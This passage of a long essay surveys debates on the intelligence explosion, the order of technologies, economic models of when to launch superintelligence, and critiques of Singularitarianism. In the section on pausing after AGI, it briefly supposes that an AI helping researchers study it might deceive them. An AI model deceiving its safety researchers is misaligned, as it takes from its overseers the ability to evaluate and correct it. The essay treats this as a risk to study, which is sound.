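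The most plausible course, according to the paper, is therefore accelerating growth while AI replaces human labour in research, then fast exponential growth, and finally a plateau. This is not very reassuring, because even if AI made research only ten times as fast, it would produce a decade of progress every year while governments still worked at their old speed.

### The argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky

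In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing about the intelligence explosion on the blog they shared. The exchange later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI's rapid rise from modest ability to overwhelming power, perhaps within weeks.

Hanson argued from economic history that machine intelligence could well cause another enormous jump in the growth rate, like those that came with farming and industry. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together. Most progress consists of many small improvements that different people make and others copy or buy, so he doubted that one project could leave everyone else behind. He also objected that Yudkowsky was relying on untested concepts of his own rather than those economists had tested on many past cases.

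Yudkowsky replied that the past is a poor guide because human brains stayed the same. Farmers, scientists and engineers could use their gains to improve almost anything else. An AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and software, which would make it better at finding the next gain, and it would not have to wait for the rest of the economy.

Events have so far favoured Hanson's view of who makes the progress. Several large companies have advanced close together, often using one another's published methods, and no small team has suddenly pulled ahead of the rest. But people still directed most of this work, so this is only weak evidence about what happens when AI does nearly all of it. Hanson's alternative also involved rapid change. Yudkowsky later reported that Hanson had predicted an economy that doubles in between a month and a year.

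*Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an unfinished online list, quotes a blunter objection from the physicist David Deutsch, who saw nothing special about AI because "we already have billions of humans". The list also includes a reply, that digital minds could run faster, copy themselves and share a single goal. This is a good answer about the number of minds and how well they cooperate, but it does not show that digital minds would keep getting smarter.

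### What chess, chips and evolution suggest

Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which begins with the first nuclear reactor, started by Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could raise the output safely because he understood neutrons, but Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody understands intelligence nearly as well.

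Yudkowsky described three possibilities for an AI that invests its ability in improving itself. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain produces a smaller one and the process soon stops. A million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would in this case achieve only a little more than one, because earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries. In an "intelligence combustion", returns are slightly better than break-even and the world economy gradually speeds up. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are far better than break-even and a single AI races ahead.

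The evidence from chess is mixed. Each doubling of computing power lets a chess program search only a fixed number of moves further ahead and raises its rating by a roughly fixed amount, which suggests that an intelligence explosion would fizzle. But chess software had also improved greatly. Yudkowsky put Deep Blue's rating at about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, and that of a later program, Deep Rybka 3, at 3,202 on 2.4 billion. This comparison overstates the improvement in software, because the figure for Deep Blue's computing power leaves out the special chess chips that did most of its searching.

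Yudkowsky also cited human evolution as support for an intelligence explosion. If each step up in intelligence were ten times harder than the one before, evolution should have needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. This is evidence against steeply rising difficulty, at least up to the human level. It is weaker evidence about higher levels, or about engineers, who work quite differently from natural selection.

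Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers all these cases and that researchers should model the causes behind each one. His example was computer chips, which had doubled in power about every eighteen months. Engineers who thought a million times faster than people do could fit as much thinking into twenty-one hours as a person could do in the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. It would be strange if they still needed eighteen months to design the next chip. He thought the economist Robert Lucas's warning applied here, that a pattern seen under one set of conditions may not hold when those conditions change.

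But Yudkowsky also described the opposite danger. Psychologists have found, in studies of Christmas shopping and other tasks, that people who imagine a project in detail predict its duration less accurately than people who just ask how long similar projects took. Even fast engineers have to wait for a factory. The paper is more useful for stating the problem than for solving it, since he gave no estimate of *k*.

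### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gave the most careful argument that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. He granted that AI might reach human level, but doubted that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by several orders of magnitude. He thought such an extraordinary prediction needs very strong evidence, and he gave four more reasons to doubt it.

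1. **Good ideas become harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one, after adjusting for inflation. Keeping chips on their usual schedule took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.
2. **A single bottleneck can hold everything up.** If an AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.
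3. **Resources and physical laws set limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
4. **Computing power does not turn directly into intelligence.** The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power had brought only steady gains.

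Thorstad also examined two well-known defences of the explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer makes a proportionately more intelligent machine, and cited how much Turing achieved with a small advantage over other people. Thorstad replied that one example from the beginning of a field, when easy discoveries remain, cannot show that the pattern will last. Bostrom argued that computers double in ability every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that progress gets easier as ability rises. The eighteenfold rise in effort shows that effort was not constant. Both replies succeed against these arguments, but they don't show that an explosion won't happen.

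The argument about chess is weaker than it looks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. A player who gains 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress can be described as steady in rating points or exponential in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. The most obvious candidate now is the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the AI can complete about half the time. This has grown at least exponentially in recent years. But an AI could do arbitrarily long tasks of the kinds in the test and still be worse than people at learning as it goes or having original ideas.

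Thorstad's figures for chips also support his opponents' case. If chips doubled in power every two years from 1971 to 2014, they improved about three-million-fold, while the research effort needed to keep up that pace rose eighteenfold. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, the supply of research would also have grown about three-million-fold, far more than was needed. In the economists' model, these figures make β about 0.19λ, so the exponent *a* is about 1 + 0.81λ, which is above 1 however much the researchers duplicate one another's work.

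This calculation assumes that research needs only thinking, but chip designers also need new factories and months of physical tests. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is therefore much stronger than his point about scarce ideas, and is essentially the objection Hanson made to Yudkowsky in 1996.

If Thorstad is right, people would have more time to notice a dangerous AI and respond, and the AI would have less power to do harm. It would also be less able to protect people from other dangers, so his argument counts against the hopes of 2000 as much as the later fears.

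### Fast progress where answers are easy to check

AI already helps with AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives early examples: AI has found better methods for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and it helps write code and run experiments for new AI systems. People outside the AI companies have begun to study the effect, and METR has published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

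Measurements of this kind cannot show whether an explosion has begun, because that depends on the returns at every level of ability, and researchers can measure only the levels AI has already reached. An exponent slightly above 1 today could fall below 1 later, or the other way round. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore suggests requiring leading companies to report how long each round of improvement takes. Acceleration also matters for risk well before it becomes an explosion. If models improve twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each one before the next arrives, unless AI speeds up their work as well.

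Mathematics shows how high the returns to intelligence can be. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By 2026, AI had also produced computer-checked proofs of old open problems, including some posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

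Mathematics suits AI because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. Companies can also train models by rewarding answers that a computer has verified. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that progress may level off in subjects where nobody has a clear way to score the answers. AI safety is partly such a subject. Lean can check a proof that a program sorts a list correctly, but it can't check a proof that an AI will stay benevolent, because nobody has stated that claim precisely. The proofs show that intelligence can have very high returns, but those returns may be higher for making AI more capable than for making it Friendly.

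### Can smarter minds change the world quickly?

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, attacked the idea of sudden change in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He accepted that people would probably build a mind smarter than their own, perhaps well before 2045, but said "not much" would happen the day after. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that a clever enough mind can solve problems just by thinking about them.

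Kelly criticised the Singularity Institute's idea that an AI could get from protein folding to a working nanodevice in little more than two days. He argued that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading everything biologists have written, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Somebody has to do the experiments, and greater intelligence does not make cells age faster. A physicist a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations can run quickly, but researchers have to check them against real cells and real atoms. He expected AI to speed up science, but not to produce instant discoveries.

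The history of protein folding supports him so far, since AlphaFold's success did not lead to an assembler. But AlphaFold is not a general superhuman mind, and such a mind might have worked out the remaining steps.

Kelly's argument has a simple mathematical form, which generalises Thorstad's example of the bottleneck. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and suppose that AI makes the thinking *s* times faster. Then:

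Overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If thinking takes half of a project's time, even an infinitely fast thinker can only double the project's speed, and if it takes nine-tenths, the limit is ten times. Defenders of the leverage claim can reply that the share is not fixed. A smarter researcher chooses better experiments, runs more of them at once and learns more from each result, so the experimental work takes less time too. This is a fair reason to expect faster science, but not to expect a nanodevice in two days.

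Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a more careful account in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) reproduces a passage in which he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does not help much if it has run out of planes. Amodei proposed asking, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

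*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on Amodei's essay, lists his five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Experiments take time. Some problems need data that nobody has. Some systems are too complex to predict well. People may resist a change or have to stay involved in it. Physical laws set absolute limits. Amodei thought that a powerful AI would gradually find ways around all of these except the last. He expected it to fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

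That is a tenfold speed-up, so by the formula above, AI would have to remove at least nine-tenths of the time that biology now takes, including much of the time spent on experiments. Amodei also expected diminishing returns to limit how much AI would help build better AI.

Kelly and Amodei both wrote mainly about benefits, and their arguments are less reassuring about harm. A doctor has to know that a drug is safe for many kinds of patient over a long time, but somebody who wants to kill people does not need a regulator's approval or years of data on side effects. Attacks on computers do not need a laboratory. The slow pace of the outside world may therefore delay cures and defences more than it delays some kinds of attack.

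### Testing drugs and repairing software

Testing a drug can take much longer than finding it, as with rentosertib, a treatment for scarring of the lungs that Insilico Medicine found with AI. The company said in 2021 that it had gone from choosing a biological target to having a candidate drug in about eighteen months. The first trial in people with the disease involved 71 patients and lasted twelve weeks, but its results did not appear in a journal until 2025. After that, a drug still needs a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, which can take years more. If a superintelligence had found the candidate in an afternoon, patients would get the drug only about a year and a half sooner.

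This is one drug, and it came from AI much weaker than the models of 2026. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so a smarter AI could help a great deal by picking better candidates, even if each trial took as long as before. Regulators can also shorten trials in an emergency, as they did for Covid-19 vaccines. The case shows that anyone who counts on AI for a medical defence against an engineered disease should allow time for testing and manufacture, though it is not evidence of how long an attacker would need.

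Software is a harder test for the leverage argument, because programmers can change it without waiting for cells to grow. In 2024 Google's AI program Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. But finding a flaw and writing a fix does not always remove the danger. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals, mainly where the owners had not installed the fix.

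The two cases show that repairs can fall behind once a flaw is on users' machines, though they cannot show how often this happens. Big Sleep found its flaw before users had installed the affected code, while the Windows flaw was already on millions of machines that Microsoft did not control. Attackers can also use AI to look for flaws, so if AI makes finding them much faster but people install corrections no sooner, machines like these will be in more danger, at least for a while.

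The leverage argument therefore depends on what is in short supply. Many programs may lack maintainers with time to read reports of flaws, write and test fixes, and get users to install them. AI can do some of that work and may eventually do most of it. Until then, paying another maintainer may do more to make such software safer than building a smarter model to find more flaws.

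## Which technology should come first?

In 2000 Yudkowsky argued that superhuman AI should arrive before nanotechnology. Bostrom turned this into a general principle, and he and several economists later worked out when it gives people a reason to hurry. Bostrom knew the Singularitarians' work, and in his first paper on the subject he cited Yudkowsky on Friendly AI and thanked Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, for comments.

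### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology that could make a lot of money. A ban that mostly works may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for replicators that can live in the wild, because a single breach could kill everyone. People do have some influence over how fast each technology develops, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies.

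For nanotechnology, this meant having defences in place before many independent powers had weapons. For biology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. A development that helps attackers and defenders equally improves safety only if a responsible country gets it first.

Bostrom's principle lies between Joy's relinquishment and Yudkowsky's refusal to hold any technology back. He thought that if a country insisted on developing assemblers without proper regulation, and persuasion had failed, other countries might have to attack it to prevent human extinction.

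Nick Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. It could advise people on policy, and it would speed up nanotechnology, shortening the time between the first dangerous replicators and the defences against them. Nanotechnology, he thought, would do little to make superintelligence safer. But it might be worth having first if it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading people, because it would make uploading much easier.

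A year later, Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the argument more simply. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can protect people from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does. Then:

Chance of survival with superintelligence first = 1 − *s*

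Chance of survival with nanotechnology first = (1 − *n*) · (1 − *s*)

The first is larger whenever *n* is above zero, even if superintelligence is by far the more dangerous technology. Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimise the overall risk.

The comparison uses the same *s* in both lines, which is right only if superintelligence would be just as dangerous whenever people built it. If another twenty years of research would make superintelligence much safer, it could be better to develop nanotechnology first.

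### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. A state risk comes from remaining in a condition, so it adds up over time. The longer a soldier keeps his head above the parapet, for example, the more likely a sniper is to hit him. A step risk comes from making a transition, and it ends when the transition is over. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running across it twice as fast does not halve the danger. Natural disasters and the chance of nuclear war are state risks, while the creation of superintelligence might be a step risk.

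Even a small state risk becomes large if it lasts long enough. If civilisation has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year, its chance of surviving *N* years is 0.999^*N*. That is about 90% for a century, 37% for 1,000 years and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000 years. Yudkowsky ended his 2006 chapter with this point. To last a million years, humanity would have to bring each yearly risk almost to zero, and he did not think human institutions had ever been that competent. He suspected that the alternatives "boil down to becoming smarter or becoming extinct".

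This is a good reason to leave the dangerous state eventually, but it gives little reason to hurry. At a risk of 0.1% a year, waiting ten years carries only about a 1% chance of destruction.

In 2014 Bostrom argued that delaying superintelligence by a decade would add little risk, because he considered the existing level of state risk low and thought extinction within that decade very unlikely. The delay would also give researchers more time to work on the control problem, which is how to make a superintelligence do what people want. They had only recently recognised this problem, so he expected them to make a lot of progress. He thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad for humanity's long-term survival, although the earlier argument for developing superintelligence first still held if its danger did not fall with time.

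Some people thought he had set the state risk too low. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have found no sign of another civilisation. Something must stop nearly all of those stars from producing a civilisation that spreads through space, and this "Great Filter" may lie ahead of us. A hostile superintelligence is unlikely to be the filter, because it would probably spread through space too and be just as visible. If the filter is ahead of us, it is more likely to be a disaster that comes before superintelligence, in which case delaying superintelligence is dangerous. But the filter may equally be in the past, at a step such as the origin of life. One participant in the discussion added that an AI could wipe out its makers without leaving their planet.

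The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *Don't worry about superintelligence* that it is rational to assume people will solve the problem of an unfriendly superintelligence, and that they should not let fear of a very improbable disaster delay the benefits of AI. His conclusion follows if the disaster is very improbable, but its probability is in dispute.

### Can people choose the order?

Vinge had argued that a country that holds back only lets somebody else develop the technology first. Bostrom noticed that researchers use this argument against funding cuts but never against increases, although extra money would be just as pointless if other countries would do the work anyway. He also replied that even if every possible technology will exist one day, it still matters who develops each one, when they do it and what else exists at the time.

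A harder problem is that technologies are linked, so funding a safer one could produce a more dangerous one first. Someone might want uploading before AI, because an uploaded person would start with human motives. But scientists trying to copy a brain will learn a great deal about how brains work, and engineers could use this knowledge to build a brain-like AI before anyone has completed an upload. Bostrom thought this might be the most dangerous kind of AI.

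The order in which people face dangers may also affect what they learn from them. In a note, Bostrom acknowledged that it might be better to face nanotechnology before superintelligence, because nanotechnology is the easier danger to understand and coping with it might force countries to cooperate. This would reverse the order he and Yudkowsky had recommended.

Another argument is that starting work on a technology early gives society more time to prepare for it. The reasoning is that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. The earlier that effort starts, the less advanced the supporting technology will be, so the longer the effort will take. Bostrom found this pattern of argument in Drexler's writing on nanotechnology, and *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university handout, applies it to AI. Bostrom presented the argument as an example of reasoning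 about other people's irrationality, without endorsing it. It supports an early start followed by slow progress rather than a race.

### A test for rushing

A simple inequality shows what someone has to believe in order to favour speed. Let *p*ᵣ be the chance that superintelligence turns out well if people rush, and *p*_d the chance if they delay. Let *h* be the chance that other technologies destroy civilisation during the delay. Delay brings a good outcome only if civilisation survives the wait and the AI then turns out well. People should therefore rush only if

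*p*ᵣ > (1 − *h*) · *p*_d

Suppose that a delayed AI has a 60% chance of turning out well. If *h* is 30%, as someone who expects a nanowar soon might estimate, rushing is better as long as the rushed AI has more than a 42% chance of turning out well. If *h* is 1%, the rushed AI needs more than a 59.4% chance. The acceptable drop in safety is therefore just under 18 percentage points in the first case and just under 0.6 points in the second.

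The argument of 2000 and Yudkowsky's decision example are both cases in which *p*ᵣ and *p*_d are equal. Rushing is then the better choice whenever there is any outside danger.

The test gives no weight to people who would die during the wait but whom an earlier superintelligence might have cured. About 60 million people die every year. The test also ignores differences among successes and among failures. A rushed AI might do what its makers want but leave one company ruling the world, and a failure might leave survivors.

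The test also does not show that waiting makes AI safer. If work stops in careful laboratories and continues in careless ones, *p*_d may be lower than *p*ᵣ, and even a safe delay would be a mistake. Any single company faces the same problem because its competitors may not wait when it does, so its *h* must include the danger from their AI as well as from pathogens and weapons. Several companies could each conclude that they should hurry, although all would be safer if they all waited.

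In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) asked how long to wait, if safety improves gradually, before launching artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. Binder found that the best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing, in percentage terms, only as fast as outside danger is reducing the chance of survival.

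Suppose that an AI launched today would have a 50% chance of causing extinction, and that each year of research removes 5% of the remaining risk. If the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, people should wait about 64 years, by which time the AI risk is down to 1.9%. If it is 1% a year, they should wait about 22 years and accept an AI risk of 16%. People who disagree about delay could therefore mostly be disagreeing about how large those other risks are.

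Binder was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. More worryingly, selfish people who want to survive should accept larger risks. So spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer, because a technique that halves the danger may persuade a selfish leader to launch an AI that he would otherwise have held back.

### How large are the other dangers?

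The best-known figures for such comparisons are the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, in *The Precipice* (2020), of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He gave one in ten for AI with the wrong goals, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, about one in a thousand for nuclear war, and only one in ten thousand for all natural dangers together. He gave no separate estimate for molecular nanotechnology, the leading danger in 2000.

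With Ord's figures for climate change, other environmental damage, unforeseen dangers and the remaining human-made ones added, the total human-made risk, excluding AI, comes to about 9% for the century, or a little under 0.1% a year. A twenty-year delay would then carry a risk of about 2%. By the test above, the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome from 60% to more than about 61%.

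These estimates are Ord's own judgements from 2020, and he thought each could easily be three times too high or too low. If the yearly risk were three times as large, the risk over twenty years would still be only about 5%. But the risk is not spread evenly over the century. AI that falls well short of superintelligence may help people design pathogens, so a delay that begins after such AI is widely available could carry a higher yearly risk than the century's average.

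Reducing *h* itself weakens the case for rushing to build a superhuman defender. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence without concentrating power, such as clean indoor air, early detection of diseases and more secure software. If such defences cut *h* from 30% to 10%, and a delayed AI has a 60% chance of turning out well, the chance of success needed to justify rushing rises from 42% to 54%.

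Buterin's proposal is useful to people with opposing views on AI, since almost everyone benefits from fewer epidemics. But defensive research can help attackers, as when a scientist working on a vaccine discovers what makes a virus more deadly. Defences that work against humans may also fail against a hostile superintelligence, so they may make waiting to build superintelligence less dangerous without removing the danger once it is built.

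### Growth and risk

Economists have asked whether faster technological progress in general makes humanity safer or less safe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises several of their models. Charles Jones of Stanford University argued in 2016 that as people get richer, they benefit less from extra consumption, while extra years of life remain valuable. A rich society may therefore do best to restrain its growth, or to direct invention towards saving lives.

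Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same idea in 2020 to argue for faster growth, and later developed the work with the economist Philip Trammell. In Aschenbrenner's model, as Bostrom describes it, humanity is in a "time of perils", when people know enough to make technologies that could destroy civilisation but cannot yet afford much protection. Faster growth may raise the danger for a while, but it also lets people afford safety sooner.

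Faster growth can improve humanity's chance of survival by shortening the dangerous period, but only if the yearly risk doesn't rise in proportion. Suppose the period lasts fifty years and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Humanity's chance of surviving it is about 61%. If growth is twice as fast and the period lasts twenty-five years, the chance rises to about 78%, provided that the yearly risk stays the same. If the yearly risk doubles as well, the chance is about 60%, roughly what it was with slower growth.

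The argument is therefore strongest for state risks. If each new invention carries its own danger, faster progress brings the same inventions closer together and gives people less time to prepare for each. The model also depends on people spending their new wealth on protection. They may not, because safety from extinction benefits everybody, and each country would rather let the others pay for it.

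In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Jones considered how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. The people in charge can switch it off at any time and keep the wealth it has produced.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people at the start value a year of life as much as six years' consumption. If every doubling of their wealth is worth as much as the last, they should run the AI for forty years, becoming about fifty-five times as rich but accepting a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the last, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a risk of about 4%.

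Both assumptions about wealth are reasonable, so the model cannot determine which policy is best. Its result also changes greatly if AI can extend people's lives. Rich people soon have little use for more goods, but they may still want more years of life, and if so they should accept a much larger total risk.

### Bostrom's case for people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper is about this last possibility. He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which considers the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future, so on that view extinction is far worse than a delay. Bostrom had mostly used the impersonal view before, but in this paper he leaves it for later work. He had touched on the person-affecting view in a 2002 footnote, writing that if a good future must include many people now alive, the daily death rate is part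 of an ongoing disaster.

Critics of AI often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thought a better comparison was risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He supposed that people have forty years left to live on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would keep everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

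(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If the superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The first figure is startling, but it means only that life expectancy would rise, not that people should accept such a risk. At 96%, people would lose forty years of life in almost all possible outcomes in exchange for living for centuries in the few that remain. Bostrom remarked that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. When he adjusted a later model for this kind of caution, the best delay became longer, but not dramatically.

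He then let safety improve over time. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5% here), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (about 0.07%), and *r* the rate at which research reduces the AI risk. His formula implies that people should launch as soon as the AI risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If research makes no progress at all, this is the same 97%. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, it is 19%. The formula gives these best delays:

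| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough. If it is very slow, people die while waiting for little improvement.

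How long to wait depends heavily on whose interests count. In the example above for Binder's model, the risk starts at 50%, research removes 5% of it a year, and the outside risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait about 64 years. Given the same facts about AI, someone who cares only about the life expectancy of people now alive should, on Bostrom's assumptions, wait about nine years and accept a 32% chance of extinction.

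People now alive also have different interests. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and the poor may have less to lose, so Bostrom thought they had more reason to want an early launch. But if a medical breakthrough slowed ageing by nine-tenths within five years, he thought it might make sense to wait fifty years, since most people could expect to still be alive by then. *Superintelligence 27* had similarly argued that once people have a fair chance of very long lives by other means, even those who care only about people now alive should become more cautious about extinction.

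### Pausing late

In the models so far, a year of research is equally useful whenever it comes. Bostrom also considered the possibility that safety work goes fastest just after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help them. He supposed a very productive period of weeks or months, then about a year of slower but still fast progress, then diminishing returns. He summed up the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best plan was often to pause for some months or a few years between building AGI and deploying it widely, and in some cases it was worth speeding up beforehand to reach that stage sooner.

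He also modelled safety tests that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. With such tests, people should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. The tests in his model were too crude to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

This advice depends on Bostrom's guess about when safety research is most productive. A system that can help researchers study it may also be able to deceive them, in which case the final stage could bring less progress than he supposed. The advice also requires someone who can stop at the right moment. Bostrom preferred a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead, because this requires no new authority and ends by itself. But he estimated that any such lead was only a few months, so the pause might be too short when it mattered most.

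He was more worried about government-imposed pauses. Such a pause might exempt military projects, move the work to less careful countries, or let computing power build up so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. An international ban might become permanent or need oppressive enforcement. He did not estimate how likely these failures were, and said that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy.

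Critics doubted that readers would notice this qualification. In a LessWrong discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter expected people to take away the surgery metaphor and a vague sense that acceleration is good. The reply was that the person-affecting view was worth studying separately because it might be one part of a more complicated moral view. Olle Häggström was harsher in *Full speed ahead*. He read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 and saw the AI race as a threat to his chance of reaching 65, so he, like Bostrom, was judging it partly by the interests of people now alive.

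In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group thought people could not prevent superintelligence but could delay it until the world was ready. In Bostrom's basic model, a delay of about fourteen years is best if the risk starts at 80% and research removes 10% of it a year. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would accept the same delay for a much smaller gain. With a 0.1% annual risk from other causes, the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 61%.

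## The movement as religion and as politics

Bostrom and the economists argued with the Singularitarians about probabilities. Other critics objected to the movement itself, calling it a religion in disguise or a plan by a few private people to remake the world without asking anyone else.

Many of these critics were thinking of Ray Kurzweil's readers rather than Yudkowsky's mailing list. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defined a singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. This dropped Yudkowsky's requirement to do something about it. Kurzweil also used "Singularity" for a different event, a period of extremely rapid technological change that he expected around 2045. In 2008 IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* described "the creed of the singularitarians" as the belief that people will soon upload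 themselves and escape death. Someone could believe this without being a Singularitarian by the definition of 2000, and the Plan had ruled out uploading as too slow. The word has not had a fixed meaning since. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, whose writer has the word on his business card, uses it for a set of views about artificial general intelligence.

### The rapture for nerds

The science journalist John Horgan made the best-known accusation that the movement is religious in a 2008 special report by IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) quotes his conclusion that the Singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision". Horgan borrowed the phrase "the rapture for nerds" from the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. In the Rapture that some Protestants expect, Jesus takes the faithful to heaven and leaves the sinners behind. Horgan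 found the longing for the Singularity understandable in a world with nuclear weapons, poverty and climate change, but he wanted engineers and scientists to work on those problems instead.

Horgan also had a scientific argument. The abstract of his *The consciousness conundrum* (2008) reports that brain specialists found the enthusiasts naive about the brain's complexity. The Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, for example, said that every brain is unique and constantly changing. IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, a reply that rejects the religious label, describes Horgan's further argument that researchers would have to crack the neural code, the rules by which signals between brain cells become thoughts, before they could copy a mind. Horgan considered cracking the code by far the hardest problem in science.

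This is a good objection to uploading, but it has little force against AI built on other principles, the route set out in the Plan. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, although nobody has deciphered the neural code. Kurzweil told critics that he relied on data showing decades of exponential growth in computing, while they pictured progress as a straight line. The data are real, but they measure computers and do not show that a person could survive as software.

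Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more careful comparison in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He studied Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, not Yudkowsky, and called their kind of popular science "Apocalyptic AI". In ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, good people suffer in a corrupt world, which God will soon replace with a perfect kingdom where they will live forever in glorified bodies. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, people suffer because their bodies make them slow to learn, quick to forget and certain to die, but technology will soon produce a virtual world where they will live forever as software. Both men also expect the dead to return as simulations. In both stories the ending is fixed in advance, by God's plan in the apocalypses and by evolution in the books.

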